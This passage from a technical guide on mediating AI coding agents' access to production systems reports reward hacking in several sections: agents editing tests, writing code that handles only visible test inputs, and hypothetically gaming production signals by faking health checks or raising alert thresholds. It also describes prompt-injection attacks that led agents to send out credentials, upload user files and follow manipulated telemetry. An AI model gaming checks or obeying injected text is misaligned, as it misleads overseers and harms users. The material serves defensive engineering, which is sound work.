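Authority depends on the proposer's role, trust is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects past performance, and the operator chooses the weights α and β. Proposals older than a set limit cannot win, and a tie goes to a person. The operator's settings strongly affect the result. In one sample rule, an agent with a trust score below 0.8 may not override a change that a person made within the past hour, but an agent with a score of 0.8 or more could override a change that an engineer made a minute ago.

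He and Yu's evidence comes from simulations. In one, an agent tried to shut down a server it wrongly believed was unused, and in another, it tried to shrink a cluster at peak traffic. The broker stopped both actions. In a load test with 10,000 simultaneous proposals, repeated runs gave identical results, and a policy decision took 11 milliseconds on average. These tests show that the mechanism works when the relevant fact is in the broker's data and someone has written a rule about it, but not how often both conditions would hold in a real company. He and Yu name hand-written policies as a limitation, because someone has to foresee each danger. The check would also miss a dependency that isn't in the provider's records.

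The paper includes a theorem stating that if every change follows an approved contract and conflicting contracts never both take effect, the system can only reach valid states. An operator still has to ensure that the real system meets these conditions and that the policies approve the right things.

The design's last safeguard, a narrow temporary credential, would be weaker on Kubernetes than on AWS. An AWS credential can be limited to a single action on a single server, but a Kubernetes role that allows a restart also allows other edits, so the credential would permit those edits until it expired. On a cluster, it seems better to have the broker decide and a narrow tool server act. The state can also change between the check and the action, which is a reason to keep the interval short.

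### A local broker for every file and network operation

The designs so far control the agent's route to production. Commey places a broker on the machine where the agent works, between the agent and every file, program and network connection. The agent runs in a sandbox, called a cell, whose only opening is a connection to the broker.

Commey's rule is to check the object that an operation will affect, because its name can mislead. Suppose the project contains a file called config.txt that is really a link to .env, a file where developers often keep passwords. If the agent asks to read config.txt, the following happens:

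1. The broker verifies the request's signature and rejects it if it is a repeat.
2. It follows the link and finds that the request is for .env.
3. It compares .env with the policy, which requires approval for files that probably contain credentials.
4. It holds the request for a person, who sees "read .env" and not "read config.txt".
5. After approval, it opens the file and confirms that this is still the file it checked.
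6. It records the decision before the operation and the result afterwards.

If the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in a second sandbox, with restrictions generated from the same policy. The program cannot use the network or start other programs.

Commey tested the prototype with 74 scripted attacks, 46 ordinary operations, and seven multi-step workflows. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved its goal, such as extracting a secret. In the ordinary operations, a simulated reviewer approved the requests.

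| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Operations completed, of 46 | Workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools, with a sandbox for commands | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker, but no sandbox around the agent itself | 12 | 43 | 4 |
| Full system | 2 | 43 | 4 |

The full system also held 14 attacks for a person to approve or refuse, so containment partly depends on that person refusing. The two attacks that succeeded sent a secret to an approved website; one encoded it, and the other split it across two requests. No check on names or objects can prevent this if the agent is allowed to both read the secret and contact the site.

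The third row of the table is Commey's approximation of the protection that many coding agents have now; Commey did not test any actual product. Many of the approximation's failures involved files that trusted software later used, such as a task file that a code editor runs when the developer opens the project. Commey also replayed ten publicly disclosed attacks on coding agents. Six got past the approximated sandbox, and none got past the full system, which blocked seven and held three for review.

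The broker added little delay. A request that did nothing took 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saved a record to disk to prevent replays. A short Python program took 26.4 milliseconds through the broker and 8.0 without it. Capacity was a tighter limit, because the broker handled one request at a time and reached about 300 file reads per second regardless of the number of clients.

The loss of function matters more. The three workflows that failed were creating a Python virtual environment, running a build that starts other programs, and committing all edited files with one common Git option. Most real builds start other programs, so the prototype could not build and test a service like checkout without changes. It also runs only on macOS. Commey tested it with scripts on one small project, so nobody has yet measured how well a real coding agent works inside it.

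While building the tests, Commey found eight flaws in the prototype. Seven came from confusing a name with the object it refers to, the kind of error the prototype was meant to prevent. In one, a reviewer approved reading a harmless certificate through a link, and the agent then pointed the link at the password file. Since a specialist repeatedly made this mistake while trying to avoid it, other teams should expect it in their own intermediaries.

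The same confusion can arise in GitOps. A manifest can identify the new version of checkout by a tag such as "v42", which someone can later attach to a different image. It can also use a digest, which is computed from the image's contents. A reviewer who approves a digest approves one particular image, so the shop's manifests should use digests.

### How current products mediate access

The large vendors' products resemble the first, second and fourth designs. The table draws on the vendors' own documentation, which describes how the products should work and cannot replace testing them.

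| Product | Where the check happens | What the rules can examine | A limit in the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent and Agentic Workflows | At the pull request, and in a filter after the agent stops | Kind, number and content of changes | Copilot's firewall does not cover MCP servers |
| OpenAI Codex | On the machine, in a sandbox with approval rules | First words of a command, and network destinations | One mode removes the sandbox |
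| Anthropic Claude Code | On the machine, in a sandbox with proxies | Files, network destinations and tool results | Some commands can run outside the sandbox |
| AWS AgentCore | At a gateway | User, tool, arguments and earlier calls in the session | Covers only calls that go through the gateway |
| Google Agent Gateway | At a gateway | Agent, tool name, labels such as "read-only", and web address | No condition for argument values |

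GitHub warns that Copilot's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Agentic Workflows is stricter. The agent's container has no secrets, a gateway in another container holds the credentials for tools, and a proxy holds the key for the model. The rules for its filter are still changing; GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) was a working draft in October.

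OpenAI explains that Codex combines a sandbox mode, which limits what commands can do, with an approval policy, which determines when the agent has to ask for approval. A developer can let a second AI agent answer the approval requests. Administrators can also set requirements that users cannot override, and OpenAI's own requirements rule out the mode that runs without a sandbox.

Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent write only in the project folder and blocks network access by default. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among routine steps, to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so little distinguished it from a legitimate request. Anthropic concludes that only enforced limits on files and network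 access would have helped.

AWS's gateway comes closest to the argument-level policy described above. It became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). With a policy attached, it refuses every call that no rule allows. It also hides tools the agent could never use from the agent's tool list, which should prevent some wasted attempts. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules based on earlier events in a session, such as one that blocks an action after a set number of uses. The shop could use such a rule to stop an agent that keeps restarting checkout. These rules cover the session's history, whereas OpenKedge also checks the state of the infrastructure.

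Google's gateway can distinguish a tool that reads from one that deletes, but the conditions listed in Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* do not include argument values, so its rules cannot distinguish scaling to five copies from scaling to zero. A team using this gateway could offer a scaling tool that accepts only two to six copies, with an admission policy as a backup. Rules based on the labels "read-only" and "destructive" are reliable only if the tools are labelled correctly. Administrators can use dry-run mode to test a policy before it blocks anything.

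### Delay, new targets and bypasses

Some engineers object that an intermediary slows work down, gives attackers a new target and tempts users to bypass it. The automatic checks measured by Commey and by He and Yu took between 4 and 11 milliseconds, while a model usually takes seconds to choose its next step. Waiting for a person's approval takes far longer, but that delay comes from the decision to require approval, which a team can limit to the few actions that need it.

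The concern about targets has more support. Tool servers hold credentials, a gateway can obtain tokens in a user's name, and both run new code. Anthropic reports that established components, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, held up across its products, while its own custom proxy failed. The proxy let an agent contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher hid instructions and an attacker's access key in a file, and the agent used the key to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session token of the agent's own virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key.

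A team can reduce this risk by using existing gateways and policy engines and writing only small tool servers itself. Giving each tool server its own identity also helps, because an attacker who takes over the log reader then cannot restart anything. An intermediary can also fail during an outage. It should then refuse the agent's calls, and engineers need emergency access that does not depend on it.

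People mostly bypass controls that block their work. Developers can turn off Codex's sandbox, and repository administrators can disable Copilot's firewall unless their organization prevents it. A broker that breaks three in seven workflows would give people a reason to bypass it too. But an intermediary can reduce interruptions. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe. Administrators can also lock the settings, and an agent on a company server can run without any credential that would make a bypass useful. On a laptop, none of the designs is reliable while the agent can reach a signed-in production session.

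The objection is therefore a good reason to build as little as possible. It does little to justify giving the agent direct access, because that would expose the same credentials to a less predictable program.

### Which design for which situation

Pull requests and a small gateway together cover everything the agent needs for the checkout repair. The choices below also depend on how well people have tested each design.

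| Situation | Design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a new version or changing settings | Pull request and GitOps controller | A person reviews every change, and the agent needs no cluster credential |
| A small team without platform engineers | Pull requests only, with people doing restarts | No new component to build or protect |
| Reading logs and deployment status | Gateway with read-only tool servers | Fast, and limited to the services involved |
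| Restarting or scaling during an incident | Gateway with rules on arguments, approval, and an admission policy | Faster than a merge, with a second check at the API server |
| Deleting or shrinking shared cloud resources | Intent broker, at first only advising a person | The danger depends on current use, but the evidence is from simulations |
| Several agents and people changing the same resources | Intent broker for conflicts, with a gateway to carry out changes | Separate rules for each agent miss conflicts between them |
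| Working on unfamiliar code on a developer's machine | Virtual machine without credentials now, object-checking broker once it supports normal builds | Files and links in the project may be traps |

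## Feeding logs and status signals back to the agent

A coding agent repairs software in a loop, in which it changes something, runs it, observes the result and revises the change. During the checkout repair, most turns of this loop take place in the sandbox, where a wrong attempt wastes a few minutes. Only the last one or two reach production, through a pull request or the gateway. At each turn the agent relies on signals such as test results and error rates. If these signals look good while the fault is still there, the agent stops too early.

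The agent's own statement that it has finished is the weakest signal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check.

### What each signal proves

| Stage | Good signal | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile | No errors | The code is valid and its parts fit together | It may do the wrong thing |
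| Test | The slow-payment test passes | Checkout behaves correctly in the cases the test covers | The real payment service may fail differently |
| Build | The pipeline finishes | An image of this version exists | Customers are still using the old version |
| Deployment request | The API server accepts it | The cluster has stored the new settings | No new copy may ever start |
| Rollout | All new copies are available | They started and passed their readiness checks | They may fail on real orders |
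| Health check | The program responds | It can handle one simple request | That request may not involve payments |
| Error rate | Few orders fail | Most of the orders that arrived went through | Orders may not be arriving at all |
| Latency | Orders finish quickly | The measured orders were fast | Fast rejections also count as quick |

After the API accepts a call, the components that act on the stored settings can still fail, for example because an image is missing or no machine has enough memory. Zhao and colleagues point out that a successful API response does not show that the service recovered.

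An agent that reads the deployment's status too soon after a change may see the old version's success. Kubernetes numbers every revision of a deployment's settings, and the status includes the latest number that the controller has processed. The tool server should wait until that number matches the current revision's before it reports on the rollout. By default, Kubernetes marks a rollout as stalled after ten minutes without progress, but it does not undo the change.

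A finished rollout shows only that the new copies passed whatever readiness check the team defined. If the team defined none, Kubernetes counts a copy as ready once its containers are running, so a checkout service that rejects every order could still complete its rollout. The readiness check should stay simple. If it called the payment service, a slow payment service would make every copy of checkout fail the check at once, and Kubernetes would stop sending customer requests to any of them. Evidence that the repair works should come from other signals.

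Error rates can mislead when a service receives no traffic. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test incident in which an inventory service became unreachable. Its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none within about a minute, so it reported no errors. The errors appeared in the cart service, which could not connect to it. An error rate should always come with the number of requests, and with the same figures from before the change.

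For checkout, the most useful signal is the number of payment calls per order, because it measures the fault directly. If the new version allows three retries, this number should never exceed four. On a quiet evening it will be close to one under both versions, because payment responds quickly and nothing needs retrying, so a low number right after a deployment then is weak evidence that the fault is fixed. The team can wait for the next busy period, or slow down the payment service in staging and watch the number there.

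Zhao and colleagues consider a recovery complete only when the service meets its objectives again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state. At the shop, orders must succeed at their usual rate and the payment service must have cleared its backlog. A team can also use these measures to trigger an automatic undo.

#### Why passing tests can be misleading

Tests check a program against written requirements, under assumptions about the environment it will run in. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes two gaps that remain even after a formal proof that the program meets its requirements. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements and what people want. The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one.

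In one example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The new version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real users' values, so the program could regenerate them on request. Nobody had written down that the database must store what its users give it.

Both gaps exist in the checkout repair. If the only requirement is to stop flooding the payment service, a version that gives up after one slow call meets it but loses orders. The stand-in for the payment service responds slowly but otherwise works correctly. The real one might complete a charge after checkout has stopped waiting, and a retry could then charge the customer twice.

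Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed in a changing world, and propose using evidence from production to keep narrowing both. When a failure that the tests missed shows up in production, people revise the requirements, the assumptions or the tests, and the agent's loop runs again. If a customer did get charged twice, the shop would add late charges to its stand-in before asking the agent for another fix.

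### OpenAI's disposable copies of an application

The best-known account of a development process built around such feedback is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). It describes a five-month project in which a team built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote the application, tests, build configuration and monitoring tools.

Each task had its own copy of the application:

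1. The agent worked in a separate folder of the repository and started the application from there.
2. The application sent its logs, metrics and traces to a small temporary store.
3. The agent queried that store and used browser tools to click through the application and take snapshots.
4. It changed the code, restarted the application and repeated the same steps.
5. When the task ended, the copy and its telemetry disappeared.

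When each task has its own copy, the telemetry shows the effects of only that task's change. In a shared staging environment, an agent might see an error caused by another agent's work and try to fix it. Separate copies also let engineers set measurable requirements. Lopopolo's examples are that the service must start in under 800 milliseconds and that no step in four important user journeys may take longer than two seconds.

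The repository was empty in late August 2025. After five months it held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review was optional. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end, averaging 3.5 pull requests each per day. Single runs often lasted more than six hours. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

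These figures measure output, and Lopopolo gives no counts of defects or outages. No second team built the same product by hand, so the estimate of time saved is hard to check. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated much of that work. Early progress was slow because the agent lacked tools and structure, and Lopopolo warns against assuming the results carry over to other projects without a similar investment.

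The project also offers little evidence about repairing a live cluster, because the telemetry setup that Lopopolo describes was local. Still, that setup seems a good pattern for the sandbox. The shop can copy it with few resources, since the checkout repair needs only one service, a stand-in and a small store for logs and metrics. A company with dozens of connected services may find that a full copy per task takes too many resources. It would then have to replace more services with stand-ins, which widens the model gap.

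### What a tool should return

In production, a few minutes of logs can exceed what a model can read at once. Long output also makes a rare but decisive line easier to miss, a risk that Zhao and colleagues call context overload. They recommend turning telemetry into short facts before the agent sees it. Each fact should name the service, the signal, the time range, the normal value and the query that produced it, with a link to the original record. For checkout, a result could look like this (the numbers are invented):

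```json
{
  "service": "checkout",
  "version": "sha256:<digest>",
  "window": "14:00-14:10 UTC",
  "orders": {"count": 1840, "failed_percent": 6.2, "normal_percent": 0.4},
  "payment_calls_per_order": {"value": 7.9, "normal": 1.1},
  "top_errors": [
    {"pattern": "payment call timed out after <n> ms", "count": 12788}
  ],
  "missing": ["traces from 14:03 to 14:05"],
  "raw": "logs/query/8841"
}
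```

From the normal values, the agent can see that eight payment calls per order is unusual. It needs the version because a new release may reword log messages, which can look like a change in behavior. The "missing" field keeps the agent from treating a gap in the data as a sign that the service is healthy. The field also works against a bias described by Zhao and colleagues, in which the services with the best monitoring are suspected most simply because they produce the most evidence.

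The link in the last field lets the agent read the underlying log lines when the summary is not enough. The tool that returns those lines needs filters for service, version, time and severity, and a limit on the number of lines. If it cuts the result short, it should report how many lines it left out. Otherwise, an agent that finds no error in the first 200 lines may conclude that there was none.

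#### How much analysis to put in the tools

An agent doing root cause analysis (RCA), the search for the origin of a failure, can use tools that return plain measurements or tools that do part of the diagnosis themselves. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds on 375 injected faults in three test applications. The table gives the results for Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest of the four models tested.

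| What the agent could use | Correct service named first | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code on the metrics, no special tools | 85.4% | 50,400 | 89 |
| Tools that return measurements | 52.7% | 53,700 | 51 |
| Tools that return anomalies and patterns | 68.8% | 142,900 | 53 |
| Tools that return ranked suspects | 82.8% | 22,800 | 36 |
| All three kinds of tool | 78.0% | 95,100 | 49 |

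Tools that returned a ranked list of suspects were nearly as accurate as free analysis in Python and took less than half the time. The agent did worse with all the tools than with only the ranking tools. The ranking was equally good in both cases, but with all the tools the agent more often abandoned a correct suspect after looking at other anomalies. When it had the ranking tools and the anomaly tools, it dropped a correct first suspect in 9.3% of runs and corrected a wrong one in only 3.8%.

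Giving the agent tools that return plain measurements alongside the ranking tools did no such harm. Accuracy was 83.6%, and the agent mostly used the measurements to check the suspected causes. This combination seems the best starting point for the shop. One tool returns a short summary that includes likely causes, and a second gives filtered access to the data behind it.

The choice also depends on the model. The three weaker models did better with prepared tools than with Python. But the smallest, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59.6% to 45.7% when the researchers added the ranking tools, even though it almost never called them. The longer tool list seems to have disrupted its search. A team that switches to a cheaper model should test its tools again.

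#### Error messages that explain the fix

An error message is also a tool result, so the agent reads it just before choosing its next step. Lopopolo's team used this by adding instructions for fixing the problem to the error messages of its linters, programs that check code against fixed rules.

The same approach works for deployment errors. "Readiness check failed" doesn't identify the cause. A better message would be: "The new copy refused connections on port 8080. The program is configured to listen on 8081. Correct the port in the manifest and open a pull request." The tool server can produce this message by comparing two settings.

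A wrong hint can mislead the agent, so a message should suggest a fix only when the program can establish the cause. The suggestion should be fixed text that the team wrote. If the tool server copies part of a log line into the suggestion, an outsider's text could reach the agent as official advice.

### How well agents diagnose faults

Agents have become much better at finding the faulty component. *OpenRCA* (Xu, 2025) reports that the best model solved 11.34% of cases in the first OpenRCA benchmark. In October 2026, Bi and colleagues ran newer models on 90 cases from eight public datasets. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex, named a correct component first in 88.9% of them. The tests differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but the gap is too large for differences between the tests alone to explain.

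| Set-up in Bi and colleagues' test | Correct component named first | Cost or time per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex, high reasoning effort | 88.9% | About 26 cents, 277 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with database queries | 85.6% | 45 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna with Codex | 68.9% | Under one cent |
| Best method without a language model | 38.9% | Not compared |
| Random guess | 5.5% | Not compared |

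Simple programs around the model worked better than specialized ones. On three mid-priced models, agents that could investigate freely, or that received all the evidence in one prompt, averaged 65% to 77%. Five published agents with hand-written investigation procedures averaged 16% to 53%. In the inventory incident, one of these five followed a procedure that had no step for reading logs, so it never saw the refused connections. Another traced the chain of calls only as far as the cart service, because the calls to inventory had stopped. Both named cart as the cause. Bi and colleagues suggest offering such procedures to the model as optional guidance.

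Cheaper models were also less consistent. GPT-6 Luna with Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases, while the passes of GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex differed by about one point. A team that tries a cheap model once on a few old incidents could easily misjudge it.

#### Finding the service without explaining the failure

Naming the faulty component is only part of a diagnosis. OpenRCA 2.0, a later benchmark with 500 cases, labels each step in a fault's spread. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy of 76.0% for naming a correct service, 61.5% for also tracing a verified path from cause to symptom, and 20.7% for naming every cause.

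To fix checkout, an agent has to find all the causes of the failure. In the similar incident that Zhao and colleagues describe, the payment service will keep failing if the agent misses its memory problem, and checkout's retries will make the next slowdown worse if the agent misses them.

Agents also invent causes. ORCA-bench tests coding agents on 1,079 tasks like those on-call engineers handle, on a live system with access to telemetry and code. Zhao and colleagues report that agents made up causes in up to 40% of its cases. The results for both benchmarks predate the strongest models in Bi and colleagues' test. Newer models may well do better, but that test scored only the component the agent named, so it doesn't show whether the explanations have improved as much.

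In Luo and colleagues' test, the agent also had trouble identifying the type of fault. Even with the best set of tools, it chose the right type from five options in only 49.0% of cases. It tended to name the most visible symptom. It labelled many memory and disk faults as processor faults, and it almost never recognized lost network packets. The type of fault determines the repair; for example, more processor time does not fix a service that runs out of memory.

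*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang et al., 2026) examined 5,000 diagnostic runs to find where they went wrong. In failed runs, the agent drifted to unrelated services, repeated shallow queries, or left decisive evidence unused. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but did not check its metrics, then went back to the service showing the symptom and blamed that one instead.

The researchers built a prototype with two safeguards against these errors: one ties the diagnosis to evidence and the other verifies it. Accuracy rose in every set-up tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The mix of errors depended more on the program around the model than on the model itself, so a team has some control over that mix.

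The shop could build a simple version of this into the gateway. Before the agent may request a restart or open a pull request, it fills in a short form:

- the suspected cause, with links to the records that support it
- the symptoms that this cause does not explain
- one other possible cause, and an observation that would distinguish the two
- the signal that should change if the repair works, and by how much

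A program can check that the links exist and that the numbers match the telemetry, but not whether the reasoning is sound. Still, an invented cause becomes easier for a reviewer to spot. The agent should also be able to report that the evidence is insufficient. Zhao and colleagues point out that handing the incident to a person can be correct when several causes fit the data equally well.

### Passing the check without fixing the fault

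An agent that works until a signal looks good may find an easier way to improve the signal than repairing the fault. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a passing test usually means the agent solved the problem. ImpossibleBench uses coding tasks that no agent can pass legitimately, so every pass is cheating. According to *Truthgate* (2026), frontier models often pass them, for example by modifying the tests or writing code that handles only the tested cases.

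*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists examples of such behavior in software tasks. Some agents changed the tests or the expected results. Others wrote code that handled only the visible test inputs, copied an existing fix from elsewhere, or reasoned about how the grading worked when choosing their final change.

The published evidence concerns tests, but an agent could satisfy production signals in similar ways. For checkout, it could:

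- lengthen the time limit in the slow-payment test
- stop retrying only for the invented customers that the test uses
- record failed orders as warnings, which the error rate does not count
- make the health check report success in every case
- raise the threshold at which the alert fires

Some of these changes look reasonable in a pull request, since an engineer might also decide that an alert is too sensitive. An agent may make them without intending to deceive, but they improve the signal whether or not customers can pay.

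The main defence is to keep the check out of the agent's reach. Restoring the official tests in a fresh sandbox, as Amazon's Sandman does, prevents the agent from editing them. But a common test runner also loads other files that the agent wrote, which can influence the result. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares such a runner with a stricter one that runs the agent's code in a separate process and checks the returned values itself. The stricter design blocks the three known tricks that the paper examines.

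Isolation does not stop an agent from writing code that works only for the cases it can see. To catch this, the pipeline needs cases the agent has not seen, preferably with values that change on every run. Random values would have exposed the key-value store that stored nothing. The shop can vary the customers, amounts and length of payment delays.

In production, evidence about a change should come from a source the change cannot affect. For example, if an agent has just edited the checkout service, that service's count of its payment calls depends on the edited code. The payment service also counts the calls it receives, and an agent that may edit only checkout cannot alter that count. A small program outside the cluster can also place a test order every minute and record whether it goes through. Alert rules and health-check settings should be kept in files that the agent cannot change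 without a separate review.

Each result should also apply to one exact version of the software. Jarmak recommends recording the software version, the version of the check and the environment in which it ran. If the agent edits the code after a successful test, the new version needs a new test. The pipeline can use image digests to refuse to deploy any image that has no result of its own.

### Telemetry as untrusted text

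Checkout's logs contain text from customers, such as the delivery notes on failed orders. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied whether outsiders could use such text to steer an agent that repairs live systems (*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, USENIX Security 2026). AIOps is the use of AI for IT operations. The simulated attackers had no special access and knew nothing about the system's internal workings.

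The researchers tested three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two kinds of agent, two models and three harmful goals, such as downgrading a program to a version with known security flaws. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. In about 90% of the 180 runs, the agent recommended or carried out the repair the attacker wanted.

| Part of the test | Attacks that succeeded |
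|---|---|
| All 180 runs | 90% |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking service | 82% |
| The more careful agent design with GPT-4.1 | 82.2% |

The manipulated telemetry gave the agent a false explanation of the incident and a harmful remedy. It contained no instruction to abandon the task, which seems to be why existing prompt injection filters often missed it. In a smaller comparison, ordinary injected commands never succeeded, and the agent identified them as malicious in more than half of the runs. A filter that looks only for commands is therefore a weak defence against manipulated logs.

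The agents sometimes added true details, such as the exact version of the web server, to the false explanation. The researchers warn that these details make the proposal more convincing to a human reviewer. An approval step helps much less if the reviewer sees only the agent's account, so reviewers also need independent evidence.

A separate model judged whether each attack in the study had succeeded, but the researchers checked 20 runs by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% rate is not a reliable estimate for current models, because the study tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are old. GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o, so current models may resist better still. Even a much lower rate would be a serious problem, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

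#### AIOpsShield

The same researchers built a defence, AIOpsShield, that works in two stages to remove outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry. It relies on most telemetry having a regular structure and on the parts written by users rarely helping with a diagnosis.

Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends a harmless marker through the application's public inputs and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can place text anywhere the marker appears. For each kind of record that contains the marker, the tool creates a template that separates the fixed parts from the untrusted ones. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

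While the agent is working, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces untrusted text with a label. A failed order at the shop might change as follows:

```text
Before: order failed, reason=payment_timeout, customer=<name>, note=<text from the customer>
After:  order failed, reason=payment_timeout, customer=Customer#12, note=DeliveryNote#7
```

The same text always receives the same label, so the agent can still see that one customer's order failed 40 times. People can still access the original records. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, and the agents' normal performance did not noticeably decline.

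The defence has several limits, most of which Pasquini and colleagues state themselves:

- It protects only the places that the first stage found. A new release can add a log message without a template, so the shop should repeat this stage for every release.
- A language model writes many of the templates, and a person should check them.
- Some telemetry has no regular structure that a template can capture.
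- It does not cover other routes to the agent, such as a malicious tool or a compromised software package.
- It can hide the cause of a fault. If an unusual character in a delivery note crashes checkout, the agent sees only a label, and a person has to read the original.

The agent does not need to read the delivery notes for most faults in checkout, including the retries. The shop can also stop logging the notes.

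#### Redacting secrets and personal data

Logs can also contain information the agent should not see, such as passwords, card numbers and customers' addresses. The agent sends what it reads to the model provider and might repeat it in a pull request. Labels like those above protect personal data too, but only in fields that have a template.

The safest method is to keep sensitive information out of the logs. Otherwise, the log collector can remove it before storage, which also protects it from everyone else who reads the logs. The tool server can then do a final check before returning a result, in line with Zhao and colleagues' advice that the broker between agent and platform should remove secrets.

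Allowing only listed fields through is more reliable than searching for patterns to remove. A pattern for card numbers misses a number that the program has encoded or split over two lines. Patterns can also remove image digests and trace identifiers, because these are long, random-looking strings like secret keys. The agent needs them to connect an error with a version or a request.

If the tool uses a public formula to compute a label from an email address, anyone who guesses the address can confirm the guess. A random label or a formula that includes a secret key prevents this. To test the whole setup, the shop can log an invented card number in staging and try to retrieve it through the agent's tools.

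### Separating the log reader from the planner

Labels and redaction miss some text that nobody anticipated. A further safeguard is to divide the work between two agents. One reads the telemetry and has no tool that can change anything. The other plans and requests changes but never sees the raw telemetry. Podala Narasimha's design works this way. STRATUS, a research system described by Zhao and colleagues, similarly separates read-only agents from a repair agent.

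For the checkout repair, the steps would be:

1. The planner asks a question, such as which errors increased after the last release.
2. The reader searches the logs and metrics and fills in a fixed form with fields for service, error type, count and time range.
3. A program rejects any value that does not fit the form. The service has to be on a list of known services, and a count has to be a number.
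4. The program repeats the reader's query and compares the counts.
5. The planner receives the form and chooses the next question or proposes a change.

The form that the reader agent fills in for the planner provides most of the protection. If it has a free-text summary field, a manipulated reader can use that field to pass the planner an instruction or a false explanation, so two agents that exchange ordinary text are not much safer than one. The form should also have no field for a recommended repair, because the attacks in Pasquini and colleagues' study worked by supplying one.

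Even a strict form can contain false or misleading information. A manipulated reader might report the wrong service, and outsiders can trigger real errors that make an accurate count misleading. The planner might then request an unnecessary restart, but it could not install a program from an attacker's website, because neither the form nor the planner's tools provide a way to specify one.

The separation may also make diagnosis worse. In Bi and colleagues' test, one of the published agents had a controller that received only summaries of the data from another part of the agent. This agent named the right component in 43.3% of cases, while an agent that queried the data itself reached 72.8% with the same models. The two agents also differed in other ways, so the summaries may explain only part of the gap.

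The shop can limit this loss by letting the reader investigate freely and the planner ask as many questions as it needs. If the form has no field for an important finding, the reader can flag the original record for an engineer. One agent is probably enough if it only drafts pull requests and the logs it reads contain no text from outsiders. The checkout agent reads customers' text and can request restarts in production, so separating the reader from the planner seems justified there.

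## Making changes that can be undone

Even the best agents sometimes misidentify the faulty component, and a correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad repair, so some of their changes to production will be wrong. The damage depends on how many customers a bad change reaches before someone notices the fault, and on whether the change can be undone.

### The order of a safe change

A safe deployment of the repaired checkout has six steps:

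1. Check the preconditions. Checkout still runs the version the agent examined, no other deployment is under way, and the old copies can handle all orders on their own.
2. Do a dry run. The API server processes the request, including its admission policies, and returns the result without storing it.
3. Save the current state, which includes the image digest, the settings and the number of copies.
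4. Apply the change to a small share of traffic. A copy of the new version runs beside the old ones and receives perhaps 5% of orders. Engineers call this a canary release.
5. Test the new copy against conditions that someone wrote down before the change.
6. Keep the change or undo it. If the conditions hold, the share grows in stages, with a new test at each stage. If they fail, all orders go back to the old copies.

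The deployment system should carry out these steps itself, so that the agent cannot skip one or declare success early. With GitOps, undoing a change also requires reverting the manifest in the repository. Otherwise the controller will redeploy the bad version to make the cluster match the repository.

A dry run catches a misspelled setting or a refusal by an admission policy, but it starts no program, so it cannot show whether the new version crashes or loses orders. Only the canary can show that. Sending it a smaller share of orders protects more customers but takes longer to expose a subtle fault. Suppose checkout handles 1,840 orders in ten minutes, of which 0.4% normally fail, and the canary receives 5% of all orders, or 92. If the new version failed on 6.2% of those, about six orders would fail within ten minutes. If it only doubled the normal failure rate, it would cause one extra failed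 order every 27 minutes, which looks like chance.

The stated conditions also have to suit the stage of the rollout. While the old version still handles 95% of orders, its retries keep the payment service slow for everyone. The new copy stops after three retries, so it may lose more orders than the old copies. If it does, requiring fewer failed orders would mean rejecting the correct repair. A better condition at this stage is that the new copy never makes more than four payment calls per order. The failure rate becomes a fair test once most copies run the new version.

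*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) presents a controller that automates much of this sequence on Kubernetes. A planner, which can be a language model, chooses one of four types of action and one target. A fixed program then checks the plan, saves the earlier state if the action requires it, changes only that target and monitors it for a set period. If a stated trigger fires during that period, the program rolls the change back. In ten test runs with a faulty new image, the controller chose to roll back the canary every time. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which monitors only CPU use, either started more copies of the faulty version or did nothing.

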